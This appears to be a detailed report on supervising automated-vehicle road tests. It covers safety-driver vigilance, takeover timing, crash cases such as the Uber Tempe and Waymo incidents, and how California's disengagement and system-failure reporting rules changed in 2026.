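unhandled failures = system failures × the operator's chance of missing each one

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. "Failure" here means an error that would cause a crash if nobody intervened.

| Illustrative case | Failures per 100,000 miles | Chance of missing each | Unhandled failures per 100,000 miles |
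|---|---|---|---|
| Early system, alert operator | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Ten times better, operator equally alert | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Ten times better, operator complacent | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| Ten times better, operator very complacent | 100 | 15% | 15 |

With a complacent operator, a tenfold improvement in the system reduces unhandled failures by only a fifth. If the operator becomes so complacent that the share of failures missed rises more than tenfold, the test becomes more dangerous than it was before the improvement. However, once the system fails fewer than 10 times per 100,000 miles, it is safer than the early arrangement even if the operator misses every failure. The dangerous stage is in between, when the system is reliable enough for the operator to trust it but still fails too often to go unwatched.

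A rise in misses on this scale is plausible. Suppose that a driver detects 90% of hazards at the start of a shift. A 30% fall in detections, like the one Greenlee and colleagues found, would leave 63%, so misses would rise from 10% to 37%. But that experiment measured decline within a single drive, and Koopman's argument is about decline over months as the software improves. To test that argument, a programme would need its operators' miss rate at several stages of development, which is hard to estimate from ordinary test records because many misses do no harm. The formula also treats all failures alike, but those that remain in a mature system may be stranger and harder to recognise.

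If Koopman is right, supervision should become stricter as the vehicle improves. Companies have a commercial reason to do the opposite, since a good record makes a second crew member look like an unnecessary expense. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, urges Congress to make companies certify that they follow their industry's own safety standards, including SAE J3018 for road testing. It also warns against blaming human drivers for crashes that begin with a fault in the technology, and dismissing a driver does not change the conditions that will make the next one complacent.

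### What a programme can do about it

SAE J3018 and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guide cover the training and oversight of safety drivers. California's 2026 rules turn some of this guidance into law. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a test driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the automated driving system's responses. The rules for test drivers do not require a camera or a second crew member to check that the driver is monitoring them.

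Selection can screen out people with poor driving records. The California DMV requires a valid licence for the previous three years, no more than one point for certain violations, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years. A manufacturer must remove a driver who stops meeting the requirements. These rules are sensible, but there is little evidence that they select for vigilance. The Tempe driver met Uber's hiring standards, and the NTSB ruled out her licensing and experience as factors in the crash. Cai and colleagues note that people vary greatly in their ability to stay attentive during automated driving. A programme could therefore test applicants with a long, uneventful simulator drive, though it would have to check whether the results predict attentiveness on the road.

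Training must teach drivers what the system can and cannot do. California requires behind-the-wheel instruction from an experienced driver, practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and instruction that matches the driver's experience to the technical maturity of the system. The most mature vehicles are a poor match for novices because they demand the most patience. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's three-week course included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and the driver in the crash had completed it. Training probably helps a driver who sees a hazard to react well, but her case shows that it does not keep a driver watching. After the crash, Uber added modules on distraction and fatigue and required at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation.

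Shift limits address tiredness more than complacency. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a compulsory break after 4.5 hours. Afterwards it limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2. The experiments suggest that even 2 hours is too long, since attention can decline within 30 or 40 minutes. The Tempe driver had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, so neither limit would have made a difference. California limits hours only for drivers of heavy-duty commercial vehicles. A two-person crew could easily swap seats every half hour, but the benefit for professional safety drivers is extrapolated from laboratory experiments.

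Besides taking notes, a second crew member can watch for hazards and notice when the safety driver stops paying attention. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends a two-person crew for early testing, and Uber went back to two-person crews when it resumed testing in December 2018. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person had reduced the safety margin, but it reasoned from one crash and not from a comparison of crews. Uber's 18 phone violations can't be used to compare one-person and two-person crews either, because they span the period before and after the change. Koopman's argument suggests keeping the second person beyond early testing, until the programme has evidence that one person is enough. A safety monitor in the passenger seat does not count as a second person if nobody is in the driver's seat.

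Camera monitoring works only if somebody acts on what it shows. Uber's new system sounded a chime when the safety driver had looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent the supervisor a report to review. The NTSB said that this system and the second crew member began to address the problem. An alarm set at 3 seconds would have sounded seven times in the three minutes before the Tempe crash. It would also have sounded during the 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes earlier, in time for a supervisor to stop the drive. This is good evidence that a camera can detect gross distraction. It can't detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about something else, and a system that treats looking at the car's own display as part of the job will miss the long looks that Cai and colleagues recorded.

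Of these measures, only staged drills directly test whether a driver notices a failure. On a closed track, an engineer with a second set of controls as a backup can make the car drift towards a dummy or fail to brake for one. The fault has to be silent because an alarm can prompt even a distracted driver to act. The Tempe driver took over promptly after an alarm while a television show was playing on her phone. The fault should also come late in a long, uneventful session. A driver who expects eight failures in 14 minutes, like the participants in George and colleagues' experiment, will look more alert than the same driver on a routine test drive. Drills may also keep drivers on guard between sessions by making failures seem less rare, though evidence from test fleets is lacking.

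Twenty drills are too few to judge one driver, but results from a whole fleet can show a decline. If a fleet's drivers catch 190 out of 200 silent faults in spring and 150 out of 200 similar faults in autumn, their miss rate has risen from 5% to 25%. The vehicle would then have to fail only a fifth as often to keep the test equally safe.

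## Deciding when to intervene and how much time there is

An operator who is watching the road can still intervene too late. The operator has to notice the hazard, judge that the automated driving system will not handle it, and press a pedal or button. The vehicle then has to respond, and it does not slow down until its brakes take hold.

Deciding when to intervene is harder than ordinary driving because the safety driver also has to judge the system. Someone driving a normal car towards a stopped truck simply brakes. A safety driver knows that the system has probably detected the truck too, and has to decide whether the system is about to brake or has failed.

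### A time budget at 25 and 45 mph

The times in this example are assumed. An alert safety driver has a foot hovering over the brake pedal, while an alert safety monitor in the passenger seat has to find and press a button on a touchscreen.

| Step | Foot over the brake | Touchscreen press |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the hazard | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Judge that the system will not handle it | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
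| Act | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Wait for the brakes to take hold | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Total delay | 1.9 s | 2.8 s |

The car then brakes at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

| | 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 45 mph (20.1 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance alone | 8.9 m | 28.9 m |
| Stopping distance, foot over the brake | 30.2 m | 67.1 m |
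| Stopping distance, touchscreen press | 40.2 m | 85.2 m |

The touchscreen adds 10 metres to the stopping distance at 25 mph and 18 metres at 45 mph. If an obstacle were just far enough away for a safety driver to stop in time, a car travelling at 45 mph with a monitor using the touchscreen would hit it at 36 mph. A car travelling at 25 mph would hit it at full speed, because the brakes would not yet have started to slow it.

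At 25 mph the car covers more than two thirds of its stopping distance before it starts to slow, even if the safety driver's foot is already over the brake pedal. A quicker decision therefore helps more than better brakes. At 45 mph the road surface matters more. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the braking distance grows from 29 to 51 metres.

One second is also an optimistic estimate of how long a monitor needs to decide whether to intervene. In the Austin incident with the reversing UPS truck, a critic counted five seconds between the monitor noticing the problem and pressing the screen. A car at 25 mph covers 56 metres in that time.

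### What the published reaction times measure

California's disengagement reports from 2015 to 2017 included drivers' reaction times. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites three analyses that put the average between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds. That is only part of the delay in a time budget, because the state's DMV counted from when the system alerted the driver to a failure until the driver had manual control. The figures leave out the time a driver needs to spot a hazard and decide that the system has missed it. They also don't cover hazards that the system flags too late or not at all, such as the pedestrian in Tempe, where the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

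These times also vary widely around the average. Lv and colleagues give Google's average as 0.84 seconds, with a range from 0.20 to 2.20. At 45 mph, a car covers 17 metres in the average time and 44 metres in the longest. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that researchers there also found a very broad range in simulated takeovers, and advised designers to plan for the range and not just the average.

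Some of the data are poor. Volkswagen's average was 3.06 seconds, but only after Lv and colleagues excluded three extreme values, the largest of which was 14,284 seconds (nearly four hours). Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, suspect the largest value was a measurement error. Nissan entered 0 seconds whenever a driver overrode the system without an alert. Delphi reported times under a second, but its drivers always kept one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the automation's cut-off switch. Lv and colleagues found no standard way to measure these times, so comparing them across companies is risky.

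Banerjee and colleagues calculated an average reaction time of 0.85 seconds across the companies, compared with 0.82 seconds for braking in ordinary test vehicles. They concluded that the driver of an automated car has to be as alert as any other driver. They also found that reaction times lengthened as miles accumulated, which fits the loss of vigilance described earlier, but the correlations were weak (0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz).

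These figures describe prototypes from about a decade ago, and a newer experiment measured a much longer response time. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), participants took an average of 2.63 seconds to respond to an accident ahead or an audiovisual cue, although they knew what they had to do. The set-up may explain part of the difference, since participants took control by pulling a trigger behind a simulated steering wheel.

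An alert can give a driver enough time to intervene. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) describes tests in which researchers injected faults into openpilot, a driver assistance system. The first alert came, on average, 2.71 to 6.08 seconds before the hazard, which is longer than the 1.8 seconds they expected a driver to need after a visual warning. But they cautioned that drivers could not count on an alert in every scenario.

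Most design research on takeovers still concentrates on the content and timing of alerts, according to *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), which considers silent failures at least as dangerous. It cites an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which the automation silently stopped keeping the car in its lane. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of the lane more often. None of these studies reports how long a professional safety driver takes to catch a silent failure. A programme can measure this for its own drivers in the staged drills described earlier, if it starts timing when the fault begins.

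*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes simulated attacks that fooled a car's driver assistance, with the simulated driver's reaction time varied and 360 runs for each setting. When the attack corrupted the steering, a driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. When it corrupted the distance to the car ahead, the figures were 53% and 42%. Steering errors leave less time because the car soon leaves its lane. Even the 1-second driver failed to prevent nearly half of the accidents in the distance case, so a testing programme cannot rely on fast reactions alone.

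### Intervening early or waiting

Suppose that a test car normally slows for a stopped truck at a gentle 2 m/s². It has to start braking 31 metres away at 25 mph, or 101 metres away at 45 mph. Before that point, a car that has missed the truck behaves exactly like one that is about to brake. After it, the operator has only a short time before even hard braking at 7 m/s² would be too late:

time left = (speed ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ normal deceleration − 1 ÷ hard deceleration)

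This gives 2.0 seconds at 25 mph and 3.6 seconds at 45 mph. The operator has already seen the truck, so the remaining steps from the earlier budget take 1.4 seconds with the pedal and 2.3 seconds with the touchscreen. The safety driver, who uses the pedal, can therefore wait for the normal braking point at either speed and still stop in time. The monitor, who uses the touchscreen, can do so at 45 mph, but a car that starts at 25 mph would still be going about 15 mph when it hit the truck.

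The faster car leaves more time to intervene only because it normally starts braking much earlier, and only if the truck is visible from over 100 metres away. If the truck comes into view at 60 metres, hard braking has to start within 4.6 seconds at 25 mph and 1.5 seconds at 45 mph. Even the safety driver, who needs 1.9 seconds, would be too late at 45 mph.

The time available also depends on how hard the system normally brakes. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the operator has 0.6 seconds at 25 mph and 1.1 seconds at 45 mph, which is too little for either control, so the operator can't safely wait to see whether the car will brake. A developer who makes the braking later and sharper should tell the safety drivers, because their old habits may no longer leave them enough time.

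Taking over before the normal braking point protects people, but nobody finds out whether the car would have braked. Waiting answers that question but endangers other road users, who never agreed to take part in the test. Engineers can recover some of the lost information through counterfactual simulation, a computer replay that estimates what would have happened without the intervention, or by staging the same scene on a track. They can't undo a collision, so on public roads the operator should intervene early.

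The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends training that helps safety drivers take control before a situation becomes unsafe. It wants companies to practise with deliberately injected faults on closed courses or in simulators, and never to run fault-injection evaluations on public roads.

TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) is the public version of the safety case for trials by the developer FiveAI in two London boroughs. It requires the safety driver to take full control when hazards or conditions fall outside the operational design domain, and when the vehicle fails to perform as expected inside it. A test engineer in the passenger seat monitors the system's health and tells the driver to disengage if there is a problem. The engineer may notice a fault that is visible only on a screen, but speaking and listening take up some of the time available to intervene.

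Neither document gives a time or distance at which to act. Drivers can apply "fails to perform as expected" only if they know where the car normally starts to slow. A programme could make the rule more definite by showing drivers the normal braking point for common situations and telling them to brake if the car passes that point without slowing. Drivers should still act sooner if they can't see far ahead or the hazard is moving unpredictably.

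A display can help the driver decide more quickly whether to intervene. *From Awareness to Intent* cites research in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers after silent failures. If the path runs straight through a stopped truck, the driver can intervene without waiting for the car to miss its braking point. A windscreen projection also keeps the driver's eyes closer to the road than a tablet does.

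### What prompted interventions at Vay

*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyses why safety drivers intervened at Vay, a company whose cars are driven by people at remote stations. The safety driver in the car was supervising a remote human, not an automated driving system. Hans works for Vay.

The study followed 25 trainee remote drivers in Las Vegas from August 2023 to December 2024. They sat at a wheel and pedals in front of three screens and drove 14,292 km on public roads with speed limits up to 35 mph, in daylight and dry weather. Each remote driver announced what they were about to do. The safety driver took over with the wheel or pedals if the remote driver departed from that plan, broke a traffic law or created a potentially unsafe situation. Hans and Adamy used video to classify 183 interventions.

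| What the remote driver did | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not respond in time to another road user or an obstacle | 69 | 37.7% |
| Began to leave the lane | 41 | 22.4% |
| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | 19.1% |
| Misjudged a light that was changing to red | 14 | 7.7% |
| Other driving errors | 24 | 13.1% |

Remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience accounted for 27 of the 35 cases of late braking. In 25 of those 27, the remote driver recognised the sign or light and called it out, but then did not brake enough. The safety driver had good reason to expect a stop, but still had to watch whether the car was slowing. The same caution applies to automated cars, because the system may detect a truck and show it on the display without braking for it.

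Sixty-one percent of the failures to respond to road users or obstacles happened below 6 mph, often at intersections. Low speed shortens the stopping distance, but at an intersection the hazard may be only a few metres away.

Interventions became much rarer over a remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy interpret this as learning, which is plausible, but only 16 of the 25 drivers drove more than 500 km. If the weaker drivers left early, the improvement would look larger than it was.

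The 183 interventions average one per 78 km, but this is not the total rate because Hans and Adamy excluded interventions caused by technical failures or other road users' mistakes. They also could not establish how many of the remaining errors would have become dangerous without the safety driver, so the study is more useful for training remote drivers than for estimating how many crashes the safety drivers prevented.

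### When a takeover goes wrong

A test driver's reasonable precaution can contribute to a collision. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype driving itself at an intersection in Mountain View, California, when a pedestrian began to cross. The car decided to yield but did not stop, so the test driver took control as a precaution. A car ahead was also yielding, and a vehicle behind the Waymo in the adjacent lane was changing lanes. The test driver had little choice but to brake, and the vehicle behind hit the back of the Waymo.

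The driver of that vehicle was legally at fault, but Banerjee and colleagues assign the automated system a significant share of the responsibility because it did not recognize in time how the scene was developing. They inferred this from written reports and limited public information about the system's design, so their diagnosis is uncertain. The case still shows that an operator who takes over in a bad situation may have no good option. If the system had slowed earlier, the driver behind would have had more warning.

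Steering can be riskier than braking because it takes the car into space the operator may not have checked. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo vehicle was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes in Mountain View. A car on its left began to move into the middle lane to get round a box truck. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing into the right-hand lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The vehicles collided at the Waymo's right rear corner, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

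In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo's chief executive wrote that the test driver had not seen the motorcycle, but that the system had been tracking both it and the car. In Waymo's simulation, the system would have avoided a collision by slowing down and moving slightly within its lane. That is credible because the response needed no space in the next lane, but it is the company's own reconstruction of a crash in which it had an interest.

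The collision report makes the takeover sound like a precaution, but Waymo's chief executive described a quick reaction to what the driver thought was an imminent collision. A driver reacting to an emergency may not have time to check a mirror, as one taking a precaution would. The motorcycle was gaining on the car by only about 3 metres a second, so a regular mirror check might have revealed it before the driver needed to act. A sensible default is to brake in lane, and to steer into another lane only if the driver already knows it is clear.

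Song and colleagues examined 168 crashes reported to California between 2015 and 2019 in which the vehicle had been driving itself beforehand. A disengagement occurred in 24% of them, and in 68% of those cases the collision was the next event. Because the sample contains only crashes, the 68% figure can't be used to estimate how often takeovers lead to crashes. Drivers also tend to take over when a collision is already likely, so a crash that follows a takeover was not necessarily caused by it. Song and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 1 in 178 reported disengagements led to a crash.

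An operator can also interrupt a correct evasive manoeuvre. Britten and Hankey (2023), in *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, tested how 36 people responded when a seemingly automated car braked or swerved to avoid a box on a test track. A driver hidden in the back seat controlled the car. Most participants looked towards the box but did not intervene, and those who intervened did so safely. Earlier studies had found that drivers could overreact during such manoeuvres, but had instructed them to intervene.

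Britten and Hankey's volunteers believed they were in a car that did not need constant supervision. Safety drivers are trained to expect failure, so they would probably intervene more often. They should experience the system's emergency braking and swerving on a closed track, so that they can recognise a correct manoeuvre when they have a fraction of a second to decide whether to override it.

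## Deciding what counts as a disengagement and recording it

After an intervention, somebody has to decide whether it counts as a disengagement. Two companies with identical cars can report very different numbers if one counts every takeover and the other only those its engineers consider necessary.

California is the best-known public source of disengagement records. From 2014, the state required companies to report disengagements during tests on its public roads. It dropped that requirement in April 2026 and now collects several narrower reports.

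### The definition California used until 2026

The old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted switching off the automated driving system as a disengagement if a failure of the technology was detected, or if safe operation required the test driver to switch the system off and take manual control immediately. In a driverless vehicle, a switch-off counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

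By 1 January each year, companies reported on the 12 months to the end of November. For each disengagement they gave the type of road, whether the vehicle had a driver, a plain-language description of the cause, and who or what started it: the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. They also gave the miles each vehicle drove in automated mode each month.

The rule left companies to decide what counted as a "failure" and when safety "required" a takeover. A driver might brake because the car is passing close to a cyclist, believing that safety requires it, while an engineer who replays the event may conclude that the car would have left enough room. A company that follows its drivers' judgement will report more disengagements than one that follows its engineers', even if their cars drive equally well.

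The department wanted companies to leave some disengagements out of their reports. Waymo (2016) quotes the department's reason for the definition, which was to ensure "that manufacturers are not reporting each common or routine disengagement".

### How Google sorted its takeovers

Google's self-driving project became Waymo in December 2016, the month of that report. In the 12 months to 30 November, its cars drove 635,868 miles in automated mode on California's public roads. They switched in and out of automated mode many times a day, so disengagements in the everyday sense numbered "many thousands" a year. Waymo reported 124 of these, leaving out about 39 of every 40 even if "many thousands" meant only 5,000.

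Waymo counted a handover as a detected failure only if the software found a problem that might affect safe operation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The main causes were lost communication between the primary and backup driving systems, odd readings from the sensors that track position and acceleration, and anomalies in key functions such as steering and braking. The computer also handed over control in many situations that needed no immediate response, which Waymo did not consider failures and left out.

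Takeovers that drivers started were harder to sort. Waymo trained its drivers to take control if they had any doubt about safety, but they could also take over to make the ride more comfortable or smooth the flow of traffic. Each time, the car recorded the circumstances and flagged them for review. Engineers could replay the event in a simulator that predicted what the car and nearby road users would have done without the takeover. They could also vary the timing, speeds and angles to create thousands of versions. Waymo used this process to identify takeovers with "safety significance", but its explanation gives no threshold.

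Waymo attributed 51 of the 124 disengagements to a "software discrepancy", 30 to an unwanted manoeuvre, 20 to a "perception discrepancy", 10 to reckless road users and 6 to wrong predictions of what others would do. The remaining 7 involved weather, construction, emergency vehicles or debris. An appendix lists each event but gives little more than the month, the type of road and one of these labels. An outside engineer could not tell from "software discrepancy" what the car had done wrong.

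It makes sense to sort takeovers, because a count of every switch-off would hide the serious events among thousands of rest breaks and comfort stops, and would make a company look worse for telling its drivers to be cautious. But Waymo built the simulator, chose the threshold and benefited from a low count, and nobody outside the company could check the events it left out. If it had published the total number of driver takeovers next to the reportable ones, readers could have seen how much the sorting lowered the count.

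### What companies report now

California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require a company that tests with a safety driver to report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure".

This is a malfunction in the driving system or another part of the vehicle that means the system can no longer be relied on to keep driving. The definition includes failures that degrade or inhibit the system's driving without stopping it altogether. The driver can respond by taking the wheel, but bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition also counts as a response.

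| | Old disengagement report | New system failure report |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs in it | Detected failures and takeovers that safety required | Test drivers' responses to system failures |
| How often | Yearly | Monthly, by the first business day on or after the 15th of the next month |
| Place | Type of road | Coordinates, precise to about 10 metres |
| Cause | Plain-language description | Plain-language description, using set categories |
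| Who or what started it | Required | Not required |
| Driverless test vehicles | Included | Covered by a separate report on immobilised vehicles |

Companies must also give the date and time of each failure. The categories for its cause are software, hardware, other road users' actions, weather, road surface or traffic conditions, construction, lost communication, other emergencies and collisions. The department can ask for more, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event, the system's steering and braking commands, and camera footage.

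A company with no failures in a month has to report that explicitly, so the department can distinguish a month without failures from a missing report. But the statement means little without the mileage, since a company that hardly drove would also have no failures to report.

Companies must now report every such failure, even if a simulated replay shows that the car would have missed the pedestrian anyway. A company could still use a replay to argue that nothing had malfunctioned, so simulation may continue to influence how many failures are reported.

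The rule for failure reports does not require them to state which control the driver used or which software version the car was running. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department added the software version to its permit forms so that it could track safety risks by version. To do that with the monthly reports, the department would have to find out which version each car was running on the day of the failure. The rule also does not list a vehicle identification number, although the rules for immobilisations and hard braking do.

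### Mileage, immobilised vehicles and hard braking

Companies now also report their test mileage monthly, with a figure for each vehicle and separate figures for tests with and without a safety driver.

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue driving, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies with a driverless testing permit must report how many minutes the vehicle was stopped before a human drove it, what they tried first, and how they moved it. They must also report whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of their vehicles got stuck within 50 metres of each other. Before this requirement, the Department of Motor Vehicles learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the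 Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

The hard-braking report covers test vehicles with or without a safety driver. California DMV requires an entry when all of these conditions apply:

- the automated driving system brakes while the vehicle is in automated mode
- the road has a posted speed limit of at least 35 mph
- the deceleration exceeds 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds
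- the vehicle loses at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph)

The last two conditions interact. A car braking at just over 5 m/s² loses only about 2.5 m/s in half a second, so it must brake for about 0.6 seconds to qualify, while at 6 m/s² half a second is enough.

Each entry records the type of object that made the system brake, its distance, how fast the car was closing on it, the speed lost and the peak braking rate. An entry can also record that the system recognised no object. Repeated entries of this kind would suggest that the car was braking for things that were not there. An ordinary disengagement count could easily miss this fault, since the system may carry on driving afterwards.

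Different reporting rules apply to vehicles in commercial service. The old disengagement rule did not cover driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial operation. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, companies with Level 4 or 5 vehicles in service now report immobilisations quarterly, and those with Level 3 vehicles report system failures in which the user took over. The hard-braking report applies only to testing.

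### Why the department changed the rules

Companies opposed a proposal to expand disengagement reporting in California. They argued that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially in tests with a safety driver, and that system failures and immobilisations are better indicators of safety. The California DMV agreed. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, from December 2025, supports replacing disengagement reporting, partly to avoid over-reporting of routine disengagements.

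In its final statement of reasons, California DMV goes further. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including "precautionary or routine interventions", and concludes that disengagement reports gave no meaningful safety insights. That description is wrong. The definition covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required, and the department had chosen it to keep routine events out. Some companies did report precautions, so the data probably contained more routine events than the definition called for. But the department could have fixed that by defining a necessary takeover more clearly.

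When the California DMV released the last of the old reports, covering more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, it noted that they were not designed for comparing companies (California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026)). The new reports standardise the format, which should help, but companies still have to decide for themselves what counts as a malfunction.

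SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected to other parts of the draft. It argued that "active travel lane" was too vague and asked whether the term would include the apron of a fire station when no engine was leaving. It also warned that a company might not report a car waiting for remote help as immobilised, since it could say that the car was still able to continue. With no time limit, such a wait could last 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

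The agency supported reporting hard braking as an early sign of crash risk, while accepting that a hard stop can reflect either excellent driving or an avoidable risk. But it pointed out that almost no roads in San Francisco would meet the 35 mph threshold, although the city had seen more automated driving than anywhere else in California. It also wanted mileage by county and large city so the department could compare safety in different driving environments.

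The final rules kept the word "active" and the 35 mph threshold, and did not add mileage by county or city. The California DMV defended the speed threshold by saying that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. That is a fair reason to treat slow streets differently, but the threshold leaves the department with almost no braking data from the streets where test cars meet the most pedestrians. A lower speed threshold and a higher braking threshold would have kept the number of reports manageable without excluding a whole city.

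The department gave companies 120 days to prepare, so monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026. Three monthly deadlines for system failure reports had passed by early December, but the department does not appear to have published any of the data. Companies can mark parts of their submissions as confidential, and California's public records law may entitle the public to a redacted version. The public record also seems to have a gap of almost nine months, because the last disengagement reports end on 30 November 2025 and the new duty started in late August.

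### Four events under both rules

These invented events show how much depends on the wording.

| Event | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Precautionary takeover.** A cyclist wobbles. The car is already slowing, but the safety driver takes over to leave more room. | Reportable only if safety required the takeover | Not reportable |
| **Software fault with handover.** The positioning software crashes, an alarm sounds and the safety driver takes the wheel. | Reportable | Reportable |
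| **Stop-button press.** A monitor in the passenger seat stops a car that is about to hit a reversing truck. | Probably reportable | Unclear, and possibly not reportable at all |
| **Missed hazard.** The car runs a stop sign. The operator does not notice, and nobody gets hurt. | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The precautionary takeover is harder to classify if engineers later discover that the system had malfunctioned. The driver was responding to the cyclist and did not know of a fault, so it is unclear whether the takeover was "in response to" the failure. A company that wants its reports to reflect the condition of its system should include the takeover.

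A software fault is the easiest case to classify if the driver takes over. If the car brings itself to a safe stop, the new rule is less clear, because one sentence limits reports to the driver's responses while the next requires companies to report all such failures, whatever simulations predict. The final statement of reasons supports the narrower reading, under which only a takeover or other response by the driver counts. Failures that the car handles safely by itself therefore go unrecorded, which may be fair to the company but hides how often they occur.

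Pressing the stop button is the most serious of the three interventions and the hardest to classify. A monitor who has only a stop button is not a test driver under California's rules, so the car would need a driverless testing permit. Under the old rule, switching off a driverless car's automated driving system for safety counted as a disengagement. But on some vehicles the system stays on and carries out the stop itself, so a company could argue that the press was not a disengagement.

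Under the new rules, the system failure report does not apply to driverless testing. The immobilisation report applies only if the car cannot continue and somebody has to retrieve or drive it, so a car that stops and then carries on does not need one. Hard braking might have to be reported on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more, but that rule covers braking by the automated driving system and does not address a stop that a person ordered. A stop button press that prevented a collision could therefore be missing from every public report.

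Suppose instead that a safety driver in the driver's seat stops the car. That would count as a response to a system failure only if the car's failure to react to the truck was a malfunction. On a narrow reading it was not, because every component worked and the software ran as written. On a broad reading it was, because a system that cannot respond to a truck in front of it is not driving reliably, whatever the reason.

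In the Tempe crash, Uber's software tracked the woman but was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so on the narrow reading Uber would have had nothing to report if the safety driver had braked in time. The broad reading fits the rule better. The rule's categories for causes include construction and other road users' actions, which are not broken parts, and the department says it wants data on safety-critical failures. Until the department settles the question, a company should use the broad reading and say so.

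Neither definition covers the missed hazard, because both apply only when something ends or interrupts automated driving. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees the car run the stop sign can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the department within 72 hours. Otherwise, only the company's recordings can show the error.

### What an internal log should hold

A company needs to log all disengagements, including those it does not have to report. Waymo was already recording every discretionary takeover in 2016, so this is practical even for a fleet with thousands of them a year. The invented entry below describes the stop-button press.

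| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and software version | Car 12, version 8.4.1 |
| Place and conditions | Elm Street, dry, daylight, 15 mph |
| Operator | Number 27, front passenger seat, 38 minutes into the session |
| Control used | Stop button on the touchscreen |
| Operator presses the button | 14:03:07.2 |
| Driving computer receives the command | 14:03:07.5 |
| Brakes take hold | 14:03:07.7 |
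| Car comes to rest | 14:03:08.7 |
| System switches off | 14:03:12.0 |
| Operator's reason | "Truck reversing towards us, car not slowing" |
| Recordings | Road video, cabin video and sensor data, from 60 seconds before the press to 30 seconds after the stop |
| Engineers' finding | System detected the truck but predicted that it would stay still |
| Reporting decision | Not an immobilisation, because the car continued by itself; decided by the safety manager |

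The separate times show where the delay arose. Here the brakes took hold half a second after the press, but the system didn't switch off until 4.8 seconds after it, so the switch-off time alone would be a poor guide to how quickly the operator reacted. The clocks in the touchscreen, driving computer and cameras have to agree, or the recorded order of events may be wrong.

The log should include every press of the stop button and every takeover, even if the operator pressed the button by mistake or the car did not respond. A press without a response may be the most important entry, because it means the stop control failed. If an operator presses the button and then grabs the wheel, the log should record both actions under one event number so that nobody counts them as two hazards.

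Operators should give their reason soon after the event, when it is safe, and before they see a replay. If the replay shows that the car would have stopped, they may remember being less worried than they were. A short voice note is enough, and it keeps the operator's eyes on the road. Engineers should add their own finding in a separate field and leave the operator's words unchanged, because a disagreement between the two accounts is useful. If operators often report that the car was not slowing when it was, they may need more training, or the car may be braking too late for people to trust it.

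The video has to start well before the button press. California can request up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a system failure, so a company that saves only the last 10 seconds may be unable to provide what is requested. The cabin camera can also show whether the operator was watching the road or looked up only when an alarm sounded.

The log should record each reporting decision, the reason for it, and the name or role of whoever made it. A manager can then check whether the company has become more lenient as a permit application approaches. If the definition changes again, as it did in 2026, the company can use the original entries to recount old events under the new rule.

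## Reading a record in which nobody pressed the stop button

A test programme's records can cover months without showing a single stop-button press. The vehicle may never have needed stopping, but a reader should first check whether anyone was recording presses.

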